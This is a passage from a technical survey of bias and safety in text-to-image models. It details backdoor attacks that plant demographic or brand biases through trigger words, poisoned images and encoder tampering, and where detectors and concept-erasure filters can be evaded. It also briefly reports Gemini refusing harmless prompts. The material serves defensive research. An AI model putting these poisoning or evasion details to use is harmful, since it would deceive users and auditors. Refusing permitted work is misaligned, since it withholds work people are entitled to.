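The projection weakens the attack only to the extent that $v$ points along a direction that $P$ removes. If $P$ removes one direction and its cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.2, the share of $v$'s length that survives is

$$\sqrt{1-0.2^2}\approx 0.98$$

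A negative mood involves faces, posture, weather and background, so it probably overlaps little with the directions for a few words. The attack can also change each of the 77 token positions in Stable Diffusion 2.1's embedding differently. A method that corrects listed words has almost no effect on a bias spread over the whole scene.

The other result is less informative about the defence, because the images largely stopped showing what the user asked for. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.364 to 0.139. A milder version might avoid this, but it would probably also leave the bias in place.

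Both defences were designed for demographic bias, but Huang and colleagues measured only emotional tone. They show example images with planted gender, cultural and religious biases but give no success rates for them. Projection might work better against a planted gender bias, which would lie closer to the directions it removes. Projection would still fail if the malicious module came after it in the software.

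They did not test fine-tuning toward a target mix of groups or methods that steer the image during denoising. Batch guidance, which estimates the mix of groups in a set of partly formed images and steers that mix toward a target, could in principle correct a planted gender bias whatever its source. It would not correct a gloomy background, because its target covers only the mix of groups.

### Planting demographic bias through training

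A backdoor can target demographic groups directly. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) trained models to add a chosen trait when two ordinary words appeared in the same prompt, so users could set off the backdoor by accident. One model, for example, generated more dark-skinned doctors when the prompt described the doctor as reading.

The attacker could be an insider, a service provider or someone who shares a modified model. An attacker could also post poisoned images online and hope that a developer collects them for training. The images and captions cost less than $20 to make. The tests used 300 varied prompts for each backdoor and 20 images per prompt.

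| Trait and model | Both trigger words: clean → backdoored | One trigger word: clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor, Stable Diffusion 2 | 18% → 81% | 13% → 33% |
| Female professor, SDXL | 9% → 69% | 15% → 49% |
| Old Chinese person, SDXL | 44% → 69% | 28% → 36% |

The images matched their prompts about as well as before the attack, so a standard utility test would not reveal it. However, prompts with only one of the trigger words also produced more of the planted trait, which gives a defender a better chance of noticing.

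A fairness score could miss these backdoors or even improve because of them. If the remaining professors were men, the clean SDXL model was 41 percentage points from an equal gender split and the backdoored one only about 19, so a test that measures distance from an equal split would rate the backdoored model as fairer. To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to compare the model's images with those from a trusted earlier version or from similar prompts without the trigger words.

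An attacker can also reinforce an existing stereotype. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a model consistently draw doctors as white men, the kind of result debiasing is meant to prevent. In *FAMEBIAS* (Roh, Yuan and Mao, 2024), tampering with the text encoder put a chosen public figure into 53% of images of people in various jobs, without any retraining.

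Naseh and colleagues tried to remove their backdoors by training the models further on as many as 50,000 clean images. This weakened the bias, but it remained stronger than in a clean model. The attack also worked when poisoned images made up only 0.2% of a set of about 200,000. But those experiments started from an already trained model, so they don't show that the same proportion would work in a full training run on billions of images.

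Checks that compare captions with images don't stop this attack, because the captions are accurate but leave out the planted trait. The researchers could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones by analysing the model's internal values, but only when they already knew the trigger words. They suggested concept erasure as another defence but did not test it.

### Can a defender find and remove a planted bias?

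In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested defences against 17 backdoors in Stable Diffusion 2. Their own method uses a vision-language model to look for traits that keep appearing unrequested and to suggest alternatives. It then retrains the generator, using CLIP to favour those alternatives. They compared it with two existing debiasing methods: UCE, which edits the generator's weights, and latent directions, which adds a group's direction inside the model.

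Three vision-language models judged how often the planted trait remained. The table shows the results for gender and race.

| Planted bias and judge | No defence | UCE | Latent directions | AutoDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Qwen | 85% | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Gender, LLaMA | 88% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Gender, Gemini | 91% | 95% | 97% | 8% |
| Race, Qwen | 95% | 95% | 95% | 7% |
| Race, LLaMA | 98% | 97% | 95% | 20% |
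| Race, Gemini | 100% | 2% | 0% | 43% |

UCE either eliminated the gender backdoor or had no effect on it, depending on the judge. Differences this large make the comparison unreliable for the older methods. AutoDebias gave steadier results, with average bias rates of 12% to 20% across all 17 backdoors. That is a large reduction from nearly 90%, but the remaining bias is still too high to call "negligible", as the paper does.

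Its detector identified the planted trait with 91.6% accuracy when given ten images. However, people had selected test images that clearly showed the trait, so the detector didn't have to find the prompts that trigger the trait, which is the harder problem for a defender who knows nothing about the attack.

The detector also flags a trait only if it appears at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. If the expected share comes from the clean model, the female-professor backdoor would narrowly escape detection, because it raises the share by 59.9 points. An attacker who shifted doctors from 50% men to 70% would stay far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more chance patterns, especially with only ten images.

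### Hidden cues that an image editor amplifies

Debiasing a generator may not be enough if the user later edits the picture with another model. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026) modified the open FLUX generator so that its images contained faint patterns, such as a car maker's logo. When a user asked a separate editing model to add a car, the model tended to add one with that logo. The attacker controlled the generator but not the editing model or the user's instructions.

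The modified generator produced the intended cue in 84% of images. After commercial editors from Google and OpenAI made edits related to the cue, the target appeared in about 48% of all the generator's images, though it would have appeared in some of them without the cue. According to human volunteers, the target appeared about 40 percentage points more often when a cue had been successfully planted than in edits without one. In nearly two-thirds of the successful attacks, people had not noticed the cue before the edit.

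The effect depended on the request. In a smaller test, a hidden car logo appeared in 45% of edits that added a car but 3% of those that added a laptop. The cues often survived resizing, screenshots and re-encoding, but Sun and colleagues did not test any debiasing method or any defence designed to remove the cues.

They also planted only logos and distinctive shapes, such as an Eastern dragon or Mount Fuji, not demographic traits. The attack may not transfer easily to gender and race, because they have no symbol with a definite form that an editor can copy, as a logo does. If it did transfer, a generator could pass every test of the demographic mix in its own images and still influence who appears when a user asks the editor to "add a doctor".

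## When does debiasing override what the prompt meant?

Debiasing overcorrects when it adds variety to a prompt that already determines who should appear. Adding variety to pictures of "a doctor" corrects a stereotype, because the prompt fits either a man or a woman. Doing the same for "the founding fathers" falsifies history, because the prompt refers to specific people.

### The Gemini episode

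In early February 2024, Google added a feature for generating images of people to its Gemini chat app. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that the app seemed to refuse to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

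In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explains that Google built Gemini's image generator on its Imagen 2 model and tuned it to show a range of people. He says a range suits prompts such as football players or someone walking a dog. Prompts that named a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or set a cultural or historical scene should have produced what they described, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

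Separately, the model became more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse images of any group. Fixing the refusals would not have fixed the Viking images, which the model produced by complying with the prompt and adding variety. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model's weights or both, so outsiders can't tell which kind of debiasing failed.

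Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised new product guidelines, launch procedures and tests. That August, Google began letting users generate images of people again with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It doesn't explain what determines when the new version varies the people it draws.

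*Imagen 3* (2024) measures fairness using generic prompts for people. Imagen 2 produced only one gender for half of those prompts, and Imagen 3 did so for 15%. These figures don't measure whether a model overrides prompts that imply a particular gender or race, so a generator that put women and Black men in every Viking crew could have scored just as well.

Two later Google model cards also give no figures on who appears in historical scenes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) advertises "historically accurate scenes" and rates the model's factuality in educational pictures with an Elo score, which is based on people's choices between competing images. The model scored 1169 and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 1050, a difference that corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The card still lists factuality as a weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite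 Image* (2026) makes the same claim and lists the same weakness. It says factuality was tested but gives no score for it.

### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error with a benchmark called DoFaiR. The researchers had GPT-4o list historical events from various periods and cultures, along with the kinds of people who took part. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence about the participants, and GPT-4o used the passages it found to label which racial or gender groups were present and which was largest. This produced 600 cases about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

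The researchers then requested pictures of the participants, with and without a diversity instruction. They could not include Gemini because Google had paused it. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders. The main score is the share of groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out, not the share of pictures that are right. If everyone at an event was white but the picture also shows Black and East Asian people, two of the seven groups are wrong and the score is 71%.

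The table shows the results for DALL·E 3 with Bansal and colleagues' instruction that anyone can hold the role regardless of gender or skin colour. The surplus is the average number of racial groups in a picture minus the number of racial groups that took part.

| Prompt | Racial groups correct | Surplus racial groups | Genders correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 | 69.7% |
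| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 1.6 | 71.8% |
| Instruction and facts a language model recalled | 60.9% | 1.8 | 78.1% |
| Instruction and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 | 79.3% |

The instruction lowered accuracy on race by 8.5 percentage points, or about 0.6 of a group per picture. The 11% average loss that Wan and colleagues emphasise is relative, not in percentage points. Without the instruction, DALL·E 3 got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong, so the instruction added to a large existing error.

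Pictures sometimes became more diverse without becoming less accurate. Averaged over two versions of the instruction, 55% of the cases about race became more diverse, and about 64% of those, or roughly a third of all the race cases, became less accurate. In some of the others, the original picture may have left out people who were really there.

Asking a language model to think step by step before writing the prompt recovered most of the loss on race but little of the loss on gender. The model could correctly infer that only men took part in an event and still plan to add women, because the instruction called for diversity.

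Looking up the facts first made the images more accurate than they were with no instruction. It is uncertain by how much, because the retrieval method used the same kind of Wikipedia search that had produced the answer key. If an article contained an error, the picture and the answer key could both repeat it, and the picture would be scored as correct.

Image generators can also get history wrong without debiasing. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three open models, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century" and no diversity instruction. One model, FLUX.1, drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries and too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education.

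"Too many" here means more than GPT-4o estimated. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.6 points on three topics with usable historical data, but no such data exist for most activities and periods. The prompts also don't name a country, and the right mix of people for a 17th-century scene depends on whether it is set in the Netherlands or India. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić treat the estimates as a rough reference for finding large errors, not as a standard that generators should meet.

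### What a score of 97% leaves out

OpenAI tested directly for this failure in March 2025. The prompts included "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person", and the score was the share of results in which people had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning it is now too easy to show much further progress.

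Because every prompt in the test has a single expected answer, the test can't show how a generator handles groups that were mixed but uneven, such as the crew of a 19th-century whaling ship. It also leaves out prompts in which the user states the attributes, because OpenAI wants the model to follow those even when the result is historically wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the full list of prompts or say how many there are.

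A generator that drew almost everyone as a white man would do very well on "the founding fathers", so the score is meaningful only alongside results for open prompts. On those, 4o also produced more varied people than DALL·E 3. Its improvement on both tests suggests that it was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, at least in easy cases. There is no comparable evidence for its successors. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 report tests for unsafe content but none for bias or historical accuracy.

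### Telling open prompts from settled ones

Many prompts determine some attributes of the people shown and leave others open. "A Roman legion" calls for men but leaves their ethnicity fairly open, since Rome recruited soldiers from across its empire. What a prompt means also depends on the user's purpose. A teacher who types "the founding fathers" probably wants a historical likeness, while a theatre director may be planning a production with a mixed cast.

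To tell a stereotype from a fact, a system needs some source of knowledge other than the associations that a generator learns from its training images. Those associations link both "a mechanic" and "the founding fathers" strongly to men, but debiasing should correct only the first link, because the second is a fact. EquiSteer's gate skips the correction when a prompt carries a strong gender signal, so it could easily treat both prompts the same way.

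Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has encouraged the confusion. Of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 reward treating all groups identically. Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions. Half require the model to distinguish between groups, such as by identifying which religious group has a stronger claim to asylum from a particular country, and the rest require it to treat groups the same. A model that always or never distinguishes will therefore fail half the benchmark. The researchers also found that telling a model to avoid bias could make it worse at recognising real differences.

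Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as who signed the Declaration of Independence, from questions of value, such as who should appear on a poster for a medical school. Retrieval helps only with questions of fact, which records can answer.

Low scores on such benchmarks may not mean that models lack the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions that common interpretation. DoFaiR's step-by-step results also give reason to doubt it, because the language model sometimes identified the right people before changing them.

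Even a well-informed system will sometimes be unsure. Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt is settled, $H$ the harm of overriding a settled prompt and $S$ the harm of leaving a stereotype in an open one. Adding variety does less expected harm when $pH < (1-p)S$, which gives

$$p < \frac{S}{S+H}$$

If a developer considers a falsified historical scene four times as bad as a stereotyped doctor, the system should add variety only when the chance that the prompt already implies who should be shown is below 20%. The formula doesn't determine how bad each error is, and people disagree about that.

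### Asking, reasoning or showing a range

A system can avoid guessing by asking the user. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that lists details that might appear in the picture and gives each one a probability and an importance score. It asks about details that are both uncertain and important, and the user can edit the list. In automated tests, up to five rounds of questions at least doubled a score for how well the picture matched what a simulated user wanted. People preferred the agent's images in more than 80% of 550 comparisons, and over 90% of participants expected such questions to be useful.

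Those tests assumed that the user had a particular picture in mind. Someone who types "a doctor" may not, and might find it tiresome to answer questions about race and gender before every image. The agent's probabilities can also inherit the bias. If it assigns a 98% probability to a mechanic being a man, it is unlikely to ask.

A lasting setting would take less effort. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) makes the target mix an explicit input and judges the images against it. The target can be equal shares, a mix suited to the context, or the user's own choice. This makes the choice visible, but the system must still recognise prompts where the target doesn't apply.

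Reasoning about the context before drawing requires nothing from the user. OpenAI's thinking mode for Images 2.0 can search the web first, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image* lists thinking and search among the model's supported features. The DoFaiR results suggest that this should help with documented events, provided that the facts take priority over any instruction to diversify. General quality ratings don't measure this benefit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image had an Elo rating of 1059 for ordinary image generation with thinking on and 1055 with it off, a difference within the margin of error. A historical test might show a much larger difference or none.

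The remaining approach is to show several images and let the user choose. OpenAI says that thinking mode can produce more than one image from a single prompt. But independently generated images may not be varied. If a generator draws men 90% of the time, all four images in a set will show men 66% of the time. Even with equal odds, all four people will have the same gender in one set out of eight. The system has to plan the set as a whole, and generating the extra images takes more computation. For a settled prompt, variety in the set is still an error, and if users always pick the stereotyped picture, the mix of published images will be as skewed as before.

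Retrieval is the best-supported approach for named historical events, while a planned set seems better suited to open prompts. Asking the user a question makes most sense when the answer would substantially change the picture and the user is likely to care, as with the theatre director.

### Should developers intervene by default?

The argument for intervening is that a generator has to give a person some appearance even when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, rejects the assumption that neutral prompts produce neutral results and treats the default person as a normative choice. Keeping the training data's mix of people is also a choice. Users can specify whom they want to see, but people missing from other users' images can't change those users' prompts.

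Opponents can point to OpenAI's admission that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions of DALL·E 3's rewriting gave human characteristics to non-human things. There is also no general agreement on the target demographic mix, so the developer imposes a contested value on people who may not know that anything has changed.

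Fairness is also a reason to object to this kind of debiasing. Wang and colleagues warn that ignoring group differences can hide past discrimination, and a racially mixed picture of the founding fathers does this by including people who were excluded from the real event.

These objections are much stronger for settled prompts than for open ones. Someone who asks for "a doctor" and gets a woman has usually lost nothing, but a pupil who asks for a historical scene and gets an inaccurate one may learn something false. This is a reason to vary people by default only where the prompt is probably open, and to let stated attributes and documented facts take precedence.

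Developers may still be tempted to do less than that, because one of the two errors is easier to see. A single screenshot of a Black Nazi soldier proves that a system overrode history, but a skew shows up only across many images. Public complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common. Disclosure would help with both errors. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that people accept diversity in generated images more readily when its context is transparent. A service that rewrites prompts could let users see and remove the words it added.

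## How do safety steering and concept erasure keep unsafe content out?

Most safety interventions start from a short description of what to avoid, often just a list of words. Depending on the method, they apply it to the prompt embedding, the model's weights or the denoising process. All of them depend on a link between the listed words and the unsafe picture, so a prompt that produces the same picture without relying on that link may get past them.

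### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. It takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so the software amplifies the difference between the noise estimate for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_p$, and the one for the unwanted content, $\epsilon_u$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_u)$$

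Here $s$ is the guidance strength. The change applies at every step of every image, so it alters harmless pictures too. If a developer uses the negative prompt for safety, users can no longer use it for their own purposes.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues designed a more selective method. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the empty prompt, whose estimate is $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and subtract a separate safety term, $\gamma$:

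$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The difference $\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is the direction in which the unsafe description would push the picture. That description is a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons", which developers can edit. The factor $\mu$ switches the correction on or off separately for each number in the latent:

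$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,\; k\,|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_u|) & \text{if } \epsilon_p-\epsilon_u<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ decides where the correction applies, and $k$ sets how quickly it reaches full strength. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap of 1.)

Suppose the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.10 with an empty prompt and 0.14 with the unsafe description. The guidance strength is 7.5, and the safety settings are medium, with $k = 1000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The table shows the effect on three prompts.

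| User's prompt | $\epsilon_p$ | $\epsilon_p-\epsilon_u$ | $\gamma$ | Guided value without safety term | With safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the unsafe content | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| Unrelated, raises this number | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated, has no effect on this number | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

For the first prompt, the safety term cancels the push toward unsafe content and adds a small push away from it. For the second, the estimate is far enough above the unsafe one that the correction is zero, which is how Safe Latent Diffusion is supposed to treat a prompt unrelated to the list.

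The third row shows that the rule is cruder than a test of similarity. It checks only whether the prompt's estimate is above the unsafe one by at least $\lambda$, rather than how far apart the two are, so an unrelated prompt can go uncorrected at one point in the latent and be changed at another. The rule can also miss a prompt that leads to an unsafe picture. If the prompt's estimates are well above those for the listed words, it gets zero correction, just as a landscape would.

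The safety term's advantage over a check of the prompt's wording is that it can respond to unsafe content already forming in the image, even if the user never named it, because the network calculates $\epsilon_u$ from the partly formed image as well as from the list.

Two further settings control timing. The software applies no corrections during a warm-up period, so that the picture's overall composition can form. A momentum term then carries part of each correction into later steps, which helps with unsafe content that covers much of the picture. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, but the software applies it only afterward.

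| Setting | Warm-up steps | $k$ | $\lambda$ | Momentum scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. On prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, Schramowski and colleagues found that the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini and the stronger ones something like a dress. On their own collection of user prompts, classifiers flagged 39% of images generated without a safeguard, 29% with the weak setting and 9% with the maximum. They estimate that the classifiers' false alarms could account for roughly all of that 9%.

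At the maximum setting, $\lambda$ is so high that nearly every number passes the test. If $\mu$ is 1 everywhere and momentum is ignored, the formula becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_u)$$

which differs from a negative prompt only in its first term. The unrelated prompt in the table's second row would then drop from 0.85 to 0.55. Safe Latent Diffusion therefore spares harmless prompts only at its milder settings, which also let more unsafe content through.

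Another problem is that putting 20 terms into one description weakens the protection. *When Safety Collides* tested the method on 500 sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produced harmful images 67% of the time without protection. Listing only sexual terms cut this to 3%, but the full list cut it only to 49%. Listing only terms about hate did not help. The directions for different kinds of harm partly cancel when the software combines them. The effect was smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, where 51% of images were harmful without protection, 8% with only the matching terms and 18% with the full list.

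The 3% is a best case because a developer rarely knows in advance which kind of harm a prompt will lead to. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that, because the direction is blended, weak guidance leaves the unsafe concept in place, while strong guidance suppresses harmless features and degrades the picture.

### Training the model away from a concept

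Anyone running an open model can leave out the safety term, so Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, build the same kind of guidance into the model's weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name, not training images.

ESD starts with two copies of the generator, one of which stays frozen. At each training step, the copy being edited partly denoises an image from a prompt that names the concept, $c$. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that image twice, once with $c$ and once with an empty prompt. The edited copy learns to match a target on the opposite side of the empty-prompt estimate:

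$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared difference between this target and the edited copy's estimate for $c$. If the concept normally moves a number in the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, the target with $\eta = 1$ is −0.1. The edited model then treats the concept's name much like a negative prompt for that concept. Ordinary guidance strengthens the effect because it amplifies the difference the prompt makes.

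The effect of erasure depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It suits erasing an artist's style, which should disappear when the user names the artist, without affecting other styles. ESD-u edits the remaining layers, which contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nudity never ask for it.

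Later comparisons don't always follow that advice. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x as its version of ESD, on the grounds that changing more of the network can badly damage other concepts. Two papers that report results for "ESD" may therefore have tested quite different interventions.

A larger $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other images. In tests of ESD-u on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Setting $\eta = 10$ removed 92% of cases but reduced accuracy by 34%.

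Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, while its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 63%. Churches were the hardest to erase, with accuracy falling only from 74% to 54%. In some of the resulting images, the model left out the crosses but kept the building.

ESD works best on a concept that one short name captures, and it can miss related ones. *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for targeting a single concept without considering others close in meaning. Erasing a long list at once may not solve this. *When Safety Collides* trained ESD-u on the 20 terms from Safe Latent Diffusion, and the share of images flagged as harmful on one benchmark fell only from 45% to 42%. The judges covered many kinds of harm, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 83% for nudity.

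The training target can be adapted to newer models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching generators, which predict a velocity that carries noise toward an image instead of predicting the noise. Some other versions add adversarial prompts to training.

### Editing attention, one concept at a time

Unified Concept Editing, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, can redirect an unsafe phrase just as it redirects "doctor". But erasing the phrase alone may not be enough, because the text encoder spreads its meaning to other words in the prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that the model still drew a puppy after they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt.

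MACE (mass concept erasure) deals with these traces first. To erase airplanes, for example, its developers take a prompt containing "airplane" and a copy in which "sky" replaces it. They then look for a new matrix $W'$ that treats the surrounding words in the first prompt as if they came from the second:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'e_i^{f} - We_i^{g}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j\lVert W'e_j^{p}-We_j^{p}\rVert^2$$

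Here $e_i^f$ is the embedding of a surrounding word in the "airplane" prompt, and $e_i^g$ is the same word's embedding in the "sky" prompt. The second sum keeps the output for ordinary words, $e_j^p$, close to the original. As in Unified Concept Editing, the objective has an exact solution that needs no training. The method leaves the word "airplane" itself untouched.

The next stage deals with that word. For each concept, the unedited model generates eight example images, and a segmentation program marks where the object appears. Training then reduces the attention that those areas pay to the concept's name:

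$$\min\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\lVert A^i_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

Here, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map for word $i$ at layer $l$ and noise level $t$, and $M$ is the mask that marks the object. The penalty is the sum of the squared masked values, so it is zero when the name has no influence in the marked region.

The change for each concept is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. Lu and colleagues concentrate the training on the later, less noisy stages of denoising. In the early stages, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still turn into a portrait of someone else, so changing those stages might damage pictures of other people named Paul.

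MACE combines its adapters by solving another least-squares problem to find a single set of weights that reproduces each adapter's effect on its own concept. Averaging the adapters would make them interfere with one another. With this method, MACE erased up to 100 concepts from one model.

Related methods differ mainly in what they replace the concept with. Forget-Me-Not only pushes the attention scores for the concept toward zero, according to *EMMA* (2025). In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier methods map every erased concept to the same neutral phrase or an empty prompt, with uneven side effects on other concepts. Their method instead chooses a suitable replacement for each erased concept.

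MACE should cope better than ESD-x with a prompt in which the surrounding words carry part of the meaning. But its first stage learns from prompts that contain the target phrase, and its second stage reduces attention to that phrase, so neither directly trains the model on prompts that describe the same thing in entirely different words. Lu and colleagues also aim to block synonyms, but an indirect description is harder to block than a synonym.

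### Changing the embedding before the image forms

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) alters the prompt embedding without changing the model's weights. It uses the embeddings of the listed unsafe phrases as the columns of a matrix $C$, which span an unsafe subspace. If $P_C$ is the projection onto that subspace, multiplying an embedding by $I-P_C$ removes its unsafe part, as in Chuang and colleagues' debiasing method.

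SAFREE first uses this to find the words responsible for unsafe meaning. It removes one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the rest and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace:

$$d_i = \lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert$$

If removing token $i$ moves the prompt away from the subspace, that token was probably pulling it closer. SAFREE flags the token if the resulting distance, $d_i$, is more than 1% above the average distance after removing each of the other tokens.

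Deleting a flagged token would disrupt the rest of the prompt, so SAFREE projects it instead:

$$p_{\text{new}} = P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

The factor $P_I$ brings the result back into the space spanned by the user's own prompt. The other tokens stay as they were.

SAFREE also varies how long it uses the altered embedding. It rounds

$$t' = 10\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{new}})\big)$$

to get a number of denoising steps, and uses the original embedding for the rest. Because a cosine runs from −1 to 1, the formula always gives between five and nine steps, a fairly small part of the 50 or so that a picture typically takes. A final adjustment weakens some of the broad features of the forming image.

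SAFREE can miss a word that only hints at something unsafe if the prompt is long, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the ordinary words all point in one direction outside the unsafe subspace, and the suggestive word keeps 90% of its length in that direction. In a ten-word prompt, removing the suggestive word leaves the prompt 1.1% farther from the unsafe subspace than removing any other word would, which is just enough for SAFREE to flag it. In a 20-word prompt, the difference is 0.5%, so SAFREE leaves the word unchanged. Several hints may also combine into an unsafe scene even if none of them stands out.

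Like Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE works less well when given a long list of terms to block, though it acts on the text and not the image. In the tests on 500 sexual prompts, listing sexual terms cut the share of harmful images from 67% to 33%, but listing every category cut it only to 63%.

Another approach is to retrain the text encoder so that it no longer gives unsafe prompts an unsafe meaning. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) does this with artificial examples. A language model trained to convert between safe and unsafe sentences supplies the text, and an image generator supplies matching pictures. In simplified form, the new encoder $T$ learns from the original encoder $T_0$ so that, for an unsafe sentence $u$ and its safe counterpart $v$,

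$$T(u)\approx T_0(v),\qquad T(v)\approx T_0(v)$$

The first condition redirects unsafe prompts, and the second keeps safe ones where they were. The new encoder can then replace the old one in an existing generator without changing the denoising network.

In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found that forcing unsafe concepts toward fixed safe targets disrupts what the encoder has learned about other concepts. They instead redirected each unsafe concept to its closest safe alternative, which recovered up to 8% of accuracy on general image-recognition tasks.

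A retrained encoder doesn't need a word list while it runs, so it may recognise phrasings that SAFREE's list would miss. But it still has to generalise from its training sentences, and it may not redirect a prompt if each sentence looks harmless and only the resulting picture is unsafe. Someone with the generator's weights can also restore the original encoder.

### Turning down individual features

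A direction built from a list of words mixes many ideas. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active features at a time. For an activation $x$, one common version calculates

$$h = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_dh+b$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ produces a long list of feature strengths, TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and the decoder matrix $W_d$ rebuilds the activation from those $k$. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to stand for something fairly specific.

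To find the features for nudity, a researcher runs the model on prompts with and without nudity and picks the features that are much more active on the first set. Turning one down means rescaling its contribution:

$$x' = x + (\alpha-1)\,h_j\,d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the activation. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If the feature isn't active, $h_j$ is zero and nothing changes, so most harmless prompts should be unaffected.

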